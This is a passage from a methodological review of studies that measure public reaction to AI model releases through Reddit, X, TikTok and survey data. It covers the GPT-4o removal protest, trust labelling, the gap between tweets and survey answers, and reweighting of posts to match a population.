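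Dai and colleagues call this a minimum, and it probably misses some posts. The broadest complaint category, frustration with a version, had no emotional theme, so an angry post about losing a companion counted only if it had another relevant label. But the added posts are less clear-cut than the first 164. Someone can object to emotional limits on a chatbot without being attached to it, or grieve for a lost conversation that had nothing to do with GPT-4o.

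The percentage also depends on what counts as a complaint. If all 582 pricing posts were complaints, and none of them overlapped with the other three themes or involved emotion, the emotional share would fall to 21%. The 406 posts were 8.3% of everything posted that week. Emotion was still unusually common among the complaints. About 12% of them had a therapy or companionship label, compared with 3.5% of the forum's posts over the full three years, although the forum's rate had risen by 2025.

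The themes in the Reddit release study point more to the model's performance. Over 46 days, posts about declining performance rose by 9.3 points, and posts about a model falling short of its hype rose by 8.8. Posts expressing frustration at a removed feature, including the loss of GPT-4o, rose by 6.8 points, while posts describing a chatbot as a personal companion fell by 4.1. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dai and colleagues, because a post mourning GPT-4o may have been counted under feature removal, and the concept method checked each post against only some of the themes.

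#### What a close reading adds

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest on X. Two researchers read all 1,482 English posts they collected with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them.

About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes, and 27% expressed attachment to it. Only 41% of the posts fitted any of the study's categories. One user who had used GPT-4o as a creative business partner called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Another, who had a companion named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

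Of the 192 posts about practical reliance, 93 also expressed attachment, which is perhaps the most useful result. For these users, reacting to lost abilities and reacting to a lost relationship may be the same thing. A creative partner, for example, has to be good at the work, but its manner and the history of working together also matter.

Lai also used word lists to test whether being denied a choice changed the kind of protest. Of the 72 posts that explicitly described a loss of choice, 31% used rights language, compared with 15% of the others. Grief language was about equally common in both groups, at 15% and 14%. This supports treating anger at being forced to switch as a separate complaint from grief. But people who write that a change was "forced" on them are likely to mention rights anyway, and a few prolific accounts could have written many of the 72 posts. Lai presents the result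 as an association but then concludes that the removal of choice was a key catalyst of the protest, which would need evidence about why people joined.

The forum counts show how common the complaint was compared with other subjects, such as pricing. A hashtag for people who want GPT-4o back can't show this, because people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use it. The close reading shows what people meant by losing GPT-4o and how one person's reasons were connected. A theme label can't distinguish a novelist who misses GPT-4o as an editor from someone who misses it as a confidant.

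Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag for eight months and had a language model classify 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 22,900 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could have up to two:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 31% |
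| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11% |

Here too, the model's ability was hard to separate from users' attachment to it. Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style or quality, 42% also cited trust or a relationship with the model, and only 11% gave no other reason.

The timing of the protest suggests that people were reacting more to the loss of GPT-4o than to faults in the first version of GPT-5. Posting peaked around 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, six months after GPT-5's launch.

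#### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

When users complain that a model has changed, researchers can also test the model. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, did this for the claim that newer models were less empathetic. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times with each of three OpenAI models. An automated system, which used a language model as the judge, scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

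| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores did not differ significantly, but one of the other two scores rose and the other fell. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled safety for a loss of empathy.

That goes further than the evidence allows. The study tested GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's API, not the GPT-5 that people were using in ChatGPT. The conversations were scripted and ten turns long, so they had none of the shared history that many users missed. The judge could have given two replies the same empathy score even though a regular user would find one cold. The test is still useful because it shows that the complaint "it lost its empathy" isn't enough to establish that a measurable ability declined.

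#### What GPT-5.1 did and didn't repair

GPT-5.1 followed in November 2025, and the negative share fell. Posts about removed features fell by 9.2 points and emotional posts by 7.8, while smaller complaints about technical problems and moderation grew. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reasonably describe this as a backlash dying down rather than a rise in enthusiasm.

Posts about limitations and censorship fell by 10.6 points after GPT-5.1, the largest fall of any theme, but the new model may not be the only cause. The window before its release opened at about the time that OpenAI publicly confirmed, on 27 September according to Wu, that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. Anger about the switching could have faded without a new model.

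### Trust around the 2023 releases

Trust might seem closer than sentiment to a judgement of what a model can do. Pessianzadeh and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to label the posts in their study of 39 Reddit forums. They found that 31% of the posts expressed trust in generative AI, 26% distrust, 41% neither and 1% both.

According to Drexel University's summary of the research, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, the monthly share of posts expressing trust rose modestly around several releases in 2023, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. Distrust rose around OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023, but OpenAI's board also dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, that month. Monthly figures can't separate reactions to the new products from reactions to the company's crisis.

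"Trust" also has a broader meaning in this study than in everyday use. One example of trust is a post by someone who enjoys having ChatGPT explain technical subjects as if advising a medieval noble. One example of distrust is a complaint that GPT-4 has become slow and returns errors. The first could simply express enjoyment, and the second could be about an outage. A rise in measured trust after a release may therefore reflect little more than a rise in satisfaction.

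The researchers labeled the reasons for trust and distrust separately. Personal experience was the most common reason for both. People cited their view of the companies more often when expressing distrust than when expressing trust, so at least some distrust was aimed at the companies behind the models.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues also conclude that people care more about whether AI works than about whether it is ethical. That is plausible, but the labels for ethical qualities are much less reliable than those for competence. When they required most annotators to agree on a quality, the best F1 score was 0.89 for competence, 0.29 for integrity and 0.24 for transparency. Most annotators chose transparency as a reason for trust in only 82 sample posts, while at least one chose it in 649. A chart of trust based on transparency would therefore depend heavily on whether the researchers required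 a majority or a single annotator.

### Which parts of a reaction can be separated

These studies can separate some causes much better than others:

| Part of the reaction | Best evidence | Likely confusion | How well the measures separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Posts about errors or missing features, and dates of outages | Looks like poor ability | Fairly well |
| Price | Posts about plans or limits, and dates of announcements | Being cut off during a task looks like unreliability | Fairly well |
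| Loss | Posts that name the removed model, and dates of its removal and return | Overlaps with style and quality | Well from other causes, poorly from ability |
| Company | Posts that name its leaders or policies | Spreads across other themes | Only with a question about it |
| Ability | Accounts of particular tasks, and tests of the model | Any of the above | Poorly |

Reactions to access and price are the easiest to identify because people usually name the cause, and because outages and price changes have dates that researchers can check. Ability is what a release is supposed to change, but reactions to it are the hardest to identify because a vague complaint such as "it got worse" fits almost any of the other causes.

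Researchers would separate these causes better if they labeled every post by answering a fixed set of questions, one for each cause. "GPT-5 cut me off after an hour and forgot the plot of my novel" would then count as a complaint about both usage limits and ability. To check the complaint about ability, researchers could give the old and new models the same long story and compare how accurately each answers questions about the plot.

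## Judging whether the posts speak for the public

Social media posts may misrepresent public opinion no matter how many are collected. A post may not give its author's actual view, people who post may differ from other AI users, and AI users may differ from the rest of the public.

### Comparing posts with their authors' survey answers

A classifier can agree perfectly with human readers and still misjudge what a post's author thinks, because the readers can misjudge it too. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues tested this in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (2021) by comparing people's tweets with their survey answers. They used an online survey that ran regularly during the COVID-19 pandemic, with about 20,000 Americans each time. At the end of the survey, they invited respondents to give their Twitter usernames, and 14% did.

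The comparison covered four targets: Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers used each person's survey answers to classify them as pro, anti or neutral on each target. For example, people who said they closely followed mask guidance counted as pro-mask, while those who ignored it or called masks ineffective counted as anti-mask. For each target, the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of people with each stance, included both frequent and occasional tweeters, and took one tweet from each person. This gave them 1,372 tweets from 1,129 people.

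Five of the researchers labelled the tweets, with two on each tweet and a third to settle disagreements. They judged what the tweet's author believed and rated their own confidence. The two annotators almost always agreed when both were very confident. Neither annotator was very confident on 61% of the lockdown tweets, and agreement on those fell to an alpha of 0.40. The comparison with the survey excludes tweets on which either annotator was not at all confident.

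The annotators identified almost none of the people who had given neutral survey answers, though 44% of answers on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns were neutral. When Joseph and colleagues excluded the neutral answers, labels of pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine and anti-lockdown matched the survey more than 90% of the time. But about 30% of the people labelled pro-mask or pro-vaccine had given the opposite answer in the survey, as had about 25% of those labelled anti-Trump.

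The 30% is partly a result of how the researchers chose the sample. If it had equal numbers of mask supporters and opponents, and the annotators labelled nearly all the supporters correctly, then about 43% of the opponents must have seemed pro-mask. Among all the respondents, 66% were pro-mask and 15% anti-mask. If 43% of those opponents also seemed pro-mask, only about 9% of the pro-mask labels would be wrong. But errors like this make a majority look larger than it is, and opponents would seem to make up 11% of the people with a definite view instead of 19%.

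Joseph and colleagues identify three causes of the mismatches:

- **Timing.** Most of the mask surveys took place in May and June 2020, but most of the tweeting about masks began in July. Some people who had told the survey they would refuse a vaccine later tweeted about getting one.
- **Different questions.** A parent who tweets that homeschooling is exhausting may still support lockdowns as a health policy. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling.
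- **Measurement error.** Annotators misread some tweets, and some respondents may have answered carelessly or given someone else's username.

Timing can't fully explain the mismatches, because two survey answers from the same person agreed much more often than a tweet and a survey answer did, however long the gap between them. In most mismatches, the tweet was also more liberal than the survey answer, which could mean that some people were reluctant to post conservative views on a left-leaning site.

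The near absence of neutral people limits what release studies can measure. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people tweet once they have made up their minds, so tweets are a poor source for studying how individuals change their opinions. The 42% of Reddit posts labelled neutral don't fill this gap, because many are requests for help or news items. Someone who has used GPT-5 for a week without forming a firm opinion probably doesn't post about it.

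For posts about AI, the mismatch between what people post about and what pollsters ask is probably a bigger problem than timing. Someone who posts "Claude cut me off again" is complaining, but might tell a pollster that they are very satisfied with Claude. Researchers could measure this mismatch by asking forum members for their usernames and their overall opinion of a model in the week they posted about it.

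### Who uses AI and who posts about it

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. Fewer adults use the sites where researchers collect posts than use chatbots. Pew's 2025 figures, as given by Dallas Express, were 26% for Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, and 21% for X, down slightly from 23%.

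Many of these people read posts but never write them. Of the 15,160 valid usernames that Joseph and colleagues collected, 48% had never posted a tweet. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) cite a count of about 8 million active accounts in the United States, based on every tweet in one 24-hour period. Even if each account belonged to a different adult and none were bots, that would be roughly 3% of the adult population.

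The share who post about AI is far smaller. The posts in the r/ChatGPT study came from 89,346 people over three years, or about one in 11,000 of ChatGPT's nearly one billion users.

Users of some products post more than users of others. In autumn 2025, the Reddit release study had about 112 usable posts a day about OpenAI's models and 40 about Anthropic's, a ratio of nearly 3 to 1. A few months later, 44% of American adults told Pew they used ChatGPT and 6% said they used Claude, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The comparison is rough because Reddit has users worldwide, but Claude's users seem to post about it more than twice as often as ChatGPT's users post about ChatGPT.

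Some uses also get more posts than others. In the Pew survey, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. But r/ChatGPT had more posts about companionship (2,926) than about therapy or support (2,253). If the forum's members use chatbots for these purposes in similar proportions to American adults, companionship produces about three times as many posts per user as emotional support.

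#### Occupations and countries

Researchers who study a single forum rarely know who its members are. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* tried to identify who was tweeting about ChatGPT, using almost 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million people posted between its launch and 1 February 2023. The researchers had GPT-4o mini label each tweet's stance and infer each user's occupation and country from their profile. On a manually checked sample, the stance labels were 87% accurate. Of the tweets, 51% were neutral, 31% positive and 18% negative.

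Among the tweets from people with an identifiable occupation, computer programmers wrote 14.3%, general and operations managers 11.2% and graphic designers 8.7%. The researchers then matched occupations to an American database that rates how much skill in writing, programming and mathematics each one requires:

| Skill the occupation requires | When people joined the discussion | Stance toward ChatGPT |
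|---|---|---|
| More programming | Earlier | |
| More mathematics | | More positive, less negative |
| More writing | Later | Less positive |

These differences are consistent but modest. A one-unit increase in the writing measure lowered the odds of a positive tweet, compared with a neutral one, by about 10%. But a single event could shift the sentiment of a whole profession's tweets. On 10 December 2022, a widely shared tweet described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and it drew many negative replies from writers, editors and art directors.

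Users in the United States wrote 26.3% of the tweets with an identifiable country, and users in India wrote 7.8%. Users in countries that score high on individualism, a measure of how far a culture puts the individual before the group, joined the discussion earlier and were more negative. Users in countries where uncertainty is less acceptable were less positive.

The paper concludes that the discussion became more critical because sceptics joined, not because early users changed their minds. The results for occupation support this, since writers joined later and were less positive. The result for individualism is evidence against it, because the countries that joined later were less negative. The paper's main evidence is that people who joined later had a lower average stance. But someone who joined in January could only tweet from January on, when early users may have become more negative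 too. Comparing early users' tweets from December and January would show whether they did.

The researchers could assign an occupation to only 31% of the users. People who list their job in their profile may be the ones who use Twitter for work, and their views of ChatGPT could differ from those of others in the same job.

#### Nearly a million tweets by journalists

One way to avoid guessing who is posting is to start from a list of people. For *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots*, Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin (2024) took the accounts of 4,071 journalists from the Twitter lists of 18 major American news outlets. They collected everything these journalists tweeted in the two months before ChatGPT's launch (534,757 tweets) and the two months after (424,623).

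Lewis and colleagues scored the tweets with LIWC, a program that calculates the percentage of words in a text that belong to categories such as positive emotion. Their statistical model allowed usual scores to differ between journalists. After ChatGPT launched, the journalists used more positive emotion words, and their tone was more positive and less negative. Their rate of negative emotion words didn't change significantly. Lewis and colleagues conclude that journalists reacted positively to ChatGPT.

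The data don't support that conclusion, because the tweets covered everything the journalists posted about, not just AI. A sports reporter's happy tweet about the World Cup final in December 2022 would count as a positive reaction to ChatGPT. The months before the launch also included the American midterm elections and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, which worried many journalists, while the months after it included Christmas and New Year.

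To account for the holidays, Lewis and colleagues adjusted for LIWC's category of religious words, which includes "Christmas" and "church", and the results held. But a tweet such as "Had the best week off with my family!" contains no religious words, so the adjustment would miss it. They also adjusted for how often Americans searched Google for "chatgpt". In that version, positive-tone words rose by 0.31 percentage points, or about one extra word in every 320, and negative emotion words rose too.

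The list of journalists is still an advantage because researchers know whom the sample covers and can count the members who said nothing about ChatGPT. To use the list well, they would label stance only in tweets about ChatGPT. If they wanted to keep measuring general mood, they could check whether the same journalists' mood rose as much from autumn to winter a year earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

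### What surveys ask

Surveys can reach people who never post, but most surveys ask about AI in general, while most posts are about one product. In June 2026, 52% of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% said AI does more harm than good, 9% said more good than harm, and 52% said equal amounts of each.

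Neither question is about ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who uses Claude every day and loves it may still fear that AI will cost their children jobs. Pew's results become more favourable as the questions get closer to people's own use:

| Question to American adults in 2026 | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Growing use of AI in daily life | 9% | 52% |
| AI's effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% |
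| AI's effect on them personally over 20 years | 23% | 31% |
| Effect of chatbots on their own productivity | 30% | 5% |

The last row counts all adults, including the half who don't use chatbots. Among users, about 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 10% said they hurt it. On Reddit, negative posts about AI models outnumber positive ones by almost two to one. Productivity and satisfaction are different, and many people who find ChatGPT useful disliked losing GPT-4o. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that the posts make users look less satisfied than they are, probably because people have more reason to post when a model fails than when it works normally.

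Posts and surveys also show different trends. From 2023 to 2025, the share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%, and the share telling Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52%. Over the same period, the negative share of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models rose by about 6 points a year. A team using those posts to measure public opinion of AI would have reported growing hostility that neither survey found. Even good surveys can show opinion changing at different rates when their questions differ. In 2026, Gallup's figure rose 8 points to 39%, while Pew's rose 2 points to 52%.

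Users may also be no more enthusiastic about AI than the rest of the public. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited has risen from 29% in 2022 to 55%. In Gallup's survey, 47% of that age group say AI does more harm than good. Researchers need separate answers from users and non-users, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks its results down by how much people use AI.

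General surveys are too small to measure reactions to most releases. Pew's June survey had 3,488 respondents. If 6% of them use Claude, the sample includes about 210 Claude users. Comparing two such surveys, from before and after a release, would give a margin of error of about 10 points on any change in those users' opinions. The comparison could not detect a change as large as the 7.7-point fall in negative posts after Claude 4.5. For ChatGPT, with about 1,500 users in the sample, the margin would be about 3.5 points. A survey of Claude users alone could match that precision, but someone would have to run it both before and after the release.

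### Counting posts, people or views

Even when researchers agree on every label, they can get very different results depending on what they count. Suppose five people post about a new model:

| Person | Posts | Opinion | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | Negative | 600 |
| Ben | 1 | Positive | 100 |
| Cara | 1 | Positive | 100 |
| Dev | 1 | Positive | 200 |
| Elif | 1 | Positive | 9,000 |

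Six of the ten posts (60%) are negative, one of the five people (20%) is negative, and negative posts received 6% of the 10,000 views. If Elif's popular post had been a complaint, these figures would have been 70%, 40% and 96%.

Counting posts describes what is on the site, counting people describes the opinions of those who post, and counting views describes what readers saw. None of these counts measures the opinions of users who didn't post. In the r/ChatGPT study, counting people instead of posts would probably change the results little, because the average author posted only 1.5 times. It could change the results a lot in Lai's study of the #Keep4o protest, where ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

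Views matter most on video sites, where a few videos get most of the attention. In June 2026, the newsletter Free Systems published *Memes > Doom*, an analysis of about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos. Its best-known result is that content embracing AI exceeds content opposing it by three to one. People sometimes describe this as a ratio of views, though the original is less clear. It says that the favourable videos "outnumber" the others, which suggests a count of videos, but it also says that the analysis weighted every topic by views.

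The researchers found the videos by searching for keywords related to positive or negative views of AI. They transcribed the videos, had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 classify them, and set the classification thresholds using hand-checked samples. The choice of keywords could greatly affect the ratio of favourable to unfavourable videos. If there were equal numbers of each, but the search found 60% of the favourable videos and 20% of the unfavourable ones, the measured ratio would be three to one.

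The ratio also depends on what counts as favourable. The analysis uses the labels "adopters" and "resisters" for the two groups because many of the videos use AI without giving an opinion of it. AI memes and effects, such as dancing pandas, make up 43% of the adopter content. Without them, a ratio of three to one would fall to about 1.7 to one. According to the analysis, the ratio doesn't mean that sentiment toward AI is positive in general. A reader also commented below it that views aren't endorsements, since people also watch videos they hate.

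The worries in videos that oppose AI also differ from those in the surveys. Creative theft is the largest topic, at 22% of this content, while job losses account for 13%. Yet 71% of American adults told Pew they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. A widespread worry doesn't necessarily make a good video, and artists are well placed to make popular videos about their grievance.

### Reweighting posts to match a population

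If researchers know who is posting, they can give more weight to groups that post too little and less to those that post too much:

population estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × favourable share within the group)

Suppose that programmers write most of the posts about a chatbot but are a small minority of its users:

| Group | Share of people posting | Share of users | Favourable among those posting |
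|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 90% | 30% |

The raw favourable share is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30, or 54%. The reweighted share is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 30, or 33%. The reweighted share is a better estimate if non-programmers who post have similar opinions to those who don't. But suppose non-programmers post mainly when they are angry, and 50% of all non-programmers are favourable. If the programmers who post are typical, the true share would then be 51%, and reweighting would have made the estimate worse.

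Cerina and Duch applied a more advanced version to the 2020 American presidential election. They collected tweets from people who had mentioned Trump or Biden, and had GPT-3.5 infer each person's age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and vote from their profile and recent tweets. They divided the population into 117,844 groups, such as Black men in Alabama aged 55 to 64 with a given income, education and past vote. The sample included nobody from most of these groups, so they used a statistical model to estimate how those groups voted from people who shared some of their characteristics.

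That still leaves the problem of the angry non-programmers, because supporters of one party may be more likely to tweet than otherwise similar supporters of the other. Cerina and Duch handle this by adding a correction to the model:

correction = log[(supporters in sample ÷ supporters in population) ÷ (others in sample ÷ others in population)]

If supporters were twice as likely as others to be in the sample, the correction would be log 2, or 0.69, and the model would lower its estimate of support. But to calculate this correction, researchers have to know how many supporters there are in the population, which is what polls are meant to measure. Cerina and Duch took that number from national forecasts based on ordinary polls, so their method estimated how the vote differed between states but relied on those polls for the national level of support.

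These are the errors in the estimated gap between the Republican and Democratic vote in each state:

| Source | Typical error (points) | States within the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4,459 Twitter users, ten tweets each | 6 | 65% |
| 30,154 Twitter users, five tweets each | 10 | 14% |
| FiveThirtyEight, a polling forecast | 5 | 88% |

The result in the first row is impressive for a sample of tweets, but partly because the model also used each state's past election results. Shifting every state's 2016 result by the true national change alone gave a typical error of only 3 points. The tweets still underrepresented Republicans after the correction. The larger sample did worse, probably in part because GPT-3.5 had fewer tweets per person from which to infer characteristics. Its intervals were also too narrow, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

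Reweighting also depends on putting people in the right groups. Cerina and Duch compared GPT-3.5's labels with those of paid human annotators. They estimate that in a sample of 1,000 people, GPT-3.5 would put about 590 more in the top income group and 183 more among college graduates than a second human annotator would. Nobody knew the users' real incomes, so some of the human labels were surely wrong too. A newer model would probably do better, but no model can infer a person's income from tweets that give no clue to it.

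The method would be harder to apply to Reddit posts about AI. Most people on r/ChatGPT posted there only once, under a pseudonym, so researchers would have to infer their characteristics from their posts elsewhere on Reddit. Researchers would also have no past election results to anchor the estimates, and general surveys don't provide the figures needed for the correction, such as the share of ChatGPT users who like GPT-5.

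A survey of ChatGPT users could supply that number. If 25% of respondents were unhappy with the current model in a month when 40% of posts were negative, researchers could use the posts to estimate how opinion moved until the next survey. They would have to assume that the relationship between posts and opinion stayed the same between surveys. A release could easily change that relationship by making unhappy users more likely to post, so the second survey would need to come soon after the release.
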